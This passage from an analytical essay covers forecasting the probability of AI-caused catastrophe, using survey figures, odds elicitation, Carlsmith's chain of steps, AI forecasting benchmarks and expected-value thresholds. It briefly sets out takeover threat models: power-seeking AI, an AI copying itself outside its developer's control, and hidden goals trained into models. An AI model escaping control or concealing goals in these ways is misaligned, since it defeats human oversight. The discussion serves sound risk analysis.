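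An answer that is more common than people predicted is sometimes right even when the majority is wrong. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so the correct answer turns out more common than predicted. This works because some respondents know the truth and also know why others miss it. There may be no such group for AI risk. Bayesian truth serum gives people a reason to say what they think, even if they are all wrong. In the example above, the 60% would earn the same 0.29 each if a faulty study had misled all of them.

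### Putting a number on a rare event

Better incentives won't help a forecaster who can't tell 1% from 0.01%. Karger and colleagues note that people give small probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and tend to ignore them otherwise. The experiment in which the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million showed that no question format is neutral, so it is sensible to use several and compare the results.

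One option is to compare the event with chances that everybody can calculate.

| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Survey figure of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a six with one die | 16.7% | 1 to 5 | ESPAI 2023 mean, no date (16.2%) |
| Rolling two sixes with two dice | 2.8% | 1 to 35 | XPT experts, extinction by 2100 (3%) |
| Rolling three sixes with three dice | 0.46% | 1 to 215 | XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2100 (0.38%) |
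| Ten heads in a row | 0.1% | 1 to 1,023 | None |
| Twenty heads in a row | 0.0001% | 1 to about a million | XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2030 (0.0001%) |

The forecaster asks whether the catastrophe is more or less likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice, then moves to likelier or rarer events until she can't tell which is more probable. The comparisons should include probabilities well above and well below any plausible answer, because a list of only tiny risks could lower her estimate.

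Odds make small probabilities easier to tell apart, because 0.1% and 0.01% both look like zero, while 1 to 999 and 1 to 9,999 are plainly different. Odds are also easier to update, since a forecaster can multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. To check whether her belief is settled, she could give a percentage one week and odds the next. If the two answers differ by a factor of five, it isn't settled, and a range would describe her view better than either number.

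A forecaster can also check that her forecasts are consistent with each other. The XPT medians for extinction by AI imply the following average yearly risks for each part of the century.

| Group | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts | 0.054% | 0.038% |

In the superforecasters' forecasts, the yearly risk rises almost fivefold after mid-century, while in the experts' it falls by about 30%. A forecaster who gave either set of numbers should ask whether she believes that pattern and, if so, why.

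Nested events allow a similar check. Dividing the probability that AI causes human extinction by the probability that it kills at least a tenth of humanity gives the chance that such a disaster ends in extinction. Using the XPT medians for 2100, that chance is very roughly 18% for superforecasters (0.38/2.13) and 25% for experts (3/12). This suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about whether AI will cause such a disaster, and much less about whether the disaster would end in extinction.

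### Long chains and missing routes

A forecaster can also break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with six steps for the period up to 2070:

- People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Making it safe is much harder than making something unsafe but attractive to use (40%).
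- Some of the systems in use seek power in very harmful ways (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- The loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the steps before it have happened. The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The main virtue of a list like this is that critics can see exactly which number to dispute. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%.

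Probability estimates for long chains of steps often come out too low because people forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge the later ones. For example, multiplying five steps that each look 50% likely on their own gives 3.1%. But suppose all five depend only on how capable AI turns out to be, so that each has a 90% chance if AI is very capable and a 10% chance if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the probability that all five happen is 29.5%, more than nine times the multiplied figure.

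Caution about individual steps compounds too. If ten independent steps each have a 99% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 90%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything, and so gives each step 90%, would put that chance at about 35%.

A chain also describes only one route. Carlsmith's covers AI systems that seek power for themselves and leaves out, for example, terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen. If one route has a 2% chance, and two others that nobody wrote down have 1.5% and 3%, the chance that at least one happens is 6.4% if they are independent. Forecasters can allow for missing routes by writing "some other route" at the bottom of the list and giving it a probability before working on the details.

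But listing more routes can push an estimate too high. People often give an event a lower probability than the total they give its parts, so a forecaster who lists 20 vivid ways to die may end up with a larger total than she believes. She should estimate the whole event directly and again from its parts, then work out why the two estimates differ instead of averaging them straight away, because the reason for the gap is the most useful information.

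### Whether AI systems can do the forecasting

Much of this work is tedious, and AI systems have recently become good at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as an ordinary language model inside a program that leads it through a long research process.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasting systems on ForecastBench, which draws questions from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, with difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively. By July 2026 the gap had mostly closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems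 from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were about 0.15, and a real but modest human lead could also produce such values. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare results on different questions, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

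Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but these are fair complaints about the baseline. *Not So Fast* also points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, compared ForecastBench entrants with those prices. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the market price, and none, including the superforecasters' median, had beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants tested. This limits what either side can claim from the market questions.

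Metaculus has a more recent comparison between humans and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the separate Metaculus Cup, an AI took first place for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in Hindustan Times.

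Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close. That seems right for questions that resolve within months. It also happened sooner than people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Parity is not a clear win, but the systems reached it more than a year before the earliest of those dates.

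AI systems' success at forecasting does not show that their estimates of p(doom) are reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes several kinds of question to which that success may not carry over. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. A forecast of catastrophe with and without safeguards is both conditional and long-range, and nobody has a record of AI forecasts over decades.

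AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among many forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Some of the specialists it consulted think one large mistake explains them all, while others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates doesn't work for AI. Telling an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster just raises every estimate about AI without working out what those views imply.

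Language models trained on much the same text may also share its errors about p(doom). Some of the best systems come from companies that build frontier AI, so they lack the independence that Sarma and colleagues recommend for forecasting institutions.

AI systems could still do useful work that people would find unbearably tedious. A forecast that allows for ten yes-or-no factors has 1,024 combinations. An AI system can estimate all of them, which a person won't do, and can check thousands of forecasts for contradictions. The institute is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success there would be encouraging but indirect evidence that AI systems can forecast real events, because researchers can't rerun history in the same way.

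### A warning and a denial in testable form

Hubinger's claim of more than 10% within a decade can be rewritten so that people can check parts of it before 2036. A sceptic who would otherwise say "0%" can use the same form. The numbers in the next two tables are illustrative and are not Hubinger's, Huang's or anyone else's.

Both forecasters are predicting whether, by 30 September 2036, fewer than 5,000 people will be alive, with the main cause being either AI acting without human direction or a weapon, such as a terrorist's pathogen, that its makers couldn't have built without AI. "New safeguards" means that by the end of 2028 the United States and China both require outside inspectors to approve a company's most capable models before the company uses them for AI research.

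| Statement (illustrative) | Warning | Sceptical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 12% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| Chance of new safeguards | 40% | 40% |
| Probability without them | 16% | 0.22% |
| Probability with them | 6% | 0.17% |
| Range | 3% to 20% | 0.05% to 0.6% |

The first row follows from the next three. For the warning, 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 6% = 12%. The two forecasters agree about politics but disagree about what inspections would achieve, since the worried one expects them to remove more than half of the risk and the sceptic less than a quarter. To get at this effect, Karger and colleagues advise asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. (Using those answers in the sum above assumes that governments are no more likely to adopt the rules in a dangerous world than in a safe one.)

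A range around a probability needs to be defined, because "12%, give or take" is ambiguous. Here, the range means that the forecaster is 90% confident their own estimate will fall inside it on 31 December 2028. Anyone can check whether it does, and a forecaster whose estimates regularly fall outside such ranges is overconfident about how much they already know.

Three nearer questions would do most of the moving:

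1. **Escape.** By 31 December 2027, METR or a government AI institute confirms that an AI system copied itself to computers outside its developer's control and ran there for at least a week.
2. **Speed.** By 30 June 2028, METR estimates that AI alone has made research at a leading company at least five times as fast.
3. **Detection.** By 31 December 2028, outside examiners find at least 95 of 100 hidden goals that developers deliberately trained into models, in a test announced in advance.

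| Question (illustrative) | Warning: chance of yes | If yes | If no | Sceptic: chance of yes | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 20% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 0.14% |
| Speed | 40% | 18% | 8% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Detection | 25% | 6% | 14% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In every row, the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current estimate. For the first question, the worried forecaster's current estimate is 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 9% = 12%.

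If we treat the answers as independent evidence, an escape, a fivefold speed-up and a failed detection test would raise the worried forecaster's estimate to about 38% and the sceptic's to about 7%, a difference of a factor of five instead of 60. The opposite answers would lower the estimates to about 3% and 0.06%. But the answers are related, because faster research would probably also produce systems better at escaping, so multiplying the likelihood ratios exaggerates both the rise and the fall.

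The table also shows a disagreement they can discuss now. The sceptic would treat an escape as evidence of about 10 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, while the worried forecaster, who half expected an escape, would treat it as only 2.3 to 1. They might find they have different kinds of escape in mind.

Karger and colleagues reject the view that worried forecasters should round up because underestimating an existential risk is a worse mistake than overestimating one. They argue that if officials ignore risks below 1%, researchers should educate the officials and leave the forecasts alone. People will also be less likely to believe forecasters who have inflated their numbers before, even for a good cause.

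### When a probability should change a decision

The greater cost of ignoring a real danger belongs in the decision, which has to weigh the size of the loss anyway. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a preventive measure and r the fraction of the expected loss that the measure removes. The expected loss is pL without the measure and p(1 − r)L with it. The measure saves prL on average, so it pays when prL is greater than C, or

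p > C/(rL)

For illustration, set L at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and r at 10%.

| Cost of the measure (illustrative) | Threshold | At p = 2% | At p = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.5% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $2 trillion | 20% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Someone who puts the probability at 2% should pay up to $200 billion for this measure, and someone who puts it at 17% should pay up to $1.7 trillion. They disagree about whether to adopt it only if it costs between those two amounts. If the cost is outside that range, a government can decide without settling whose probability is right.

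People may still have to argue about r, the share of the risk that a measure would remove. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they can learn little from a bare 20% about whether any particular action would change it. In the example, a person who puts the risk at 17% but thinks the measure removes only 1% of it values the measure at $170 billion. That is less than the $200 billion it is worth to a person who puts the risk at 2% and thinks the measure removes 10% of it. Surveys publish many estimates of p, the probability of the harm, but hardly any of r.

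A measure that slows AI may delay medical advances, so its cost, C, has to include the people those advances would have saved as well as money. When several measures compete for the same budget, passing the threshold isn't enough to justify choosing one. Karger and colleagues give the example of a $1 million policy that reduces a risk by 1% and a $100 million policy that reduces it by 2%. The first reduces far more risk per dollar, but a government that can spend $100 million and has to choose one should take the second.

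The formula has a well-known weakness when L is enormous. Some philosophers count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, which could make L a million times larger. With r still at 10%, a measure costing $1 trillion would then be worth its cost at any probability above one in ten million. Nobody can tell a risk of one in ten million from one in ten billion, yet which estimate we used would decide whether to spend the trillion dollars. The same reasoning could justify spending the money to prevent any disaster someone described, if the described loss were large enough. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet and can always raise the promise to offset the victim's disbelief.

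The main reply is that warnings about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes. If L is $100 trillion and future generations are left out, even the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify spending up to $38 billion on a measure that removes a tenth of the risk. This is a good reply for people whose estimates are about that size, but not for a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and so should pay no more than $10 million for the same measure.

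It also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that 0.38% is too unreliable to use. But a measure that costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk passes at 0.38%, 2% and 17%, so judging it doesn't require a reliable p within that range. It does require a reliable r, because a measure that has no effect, or makes AI more dangerous, fails at every probability.
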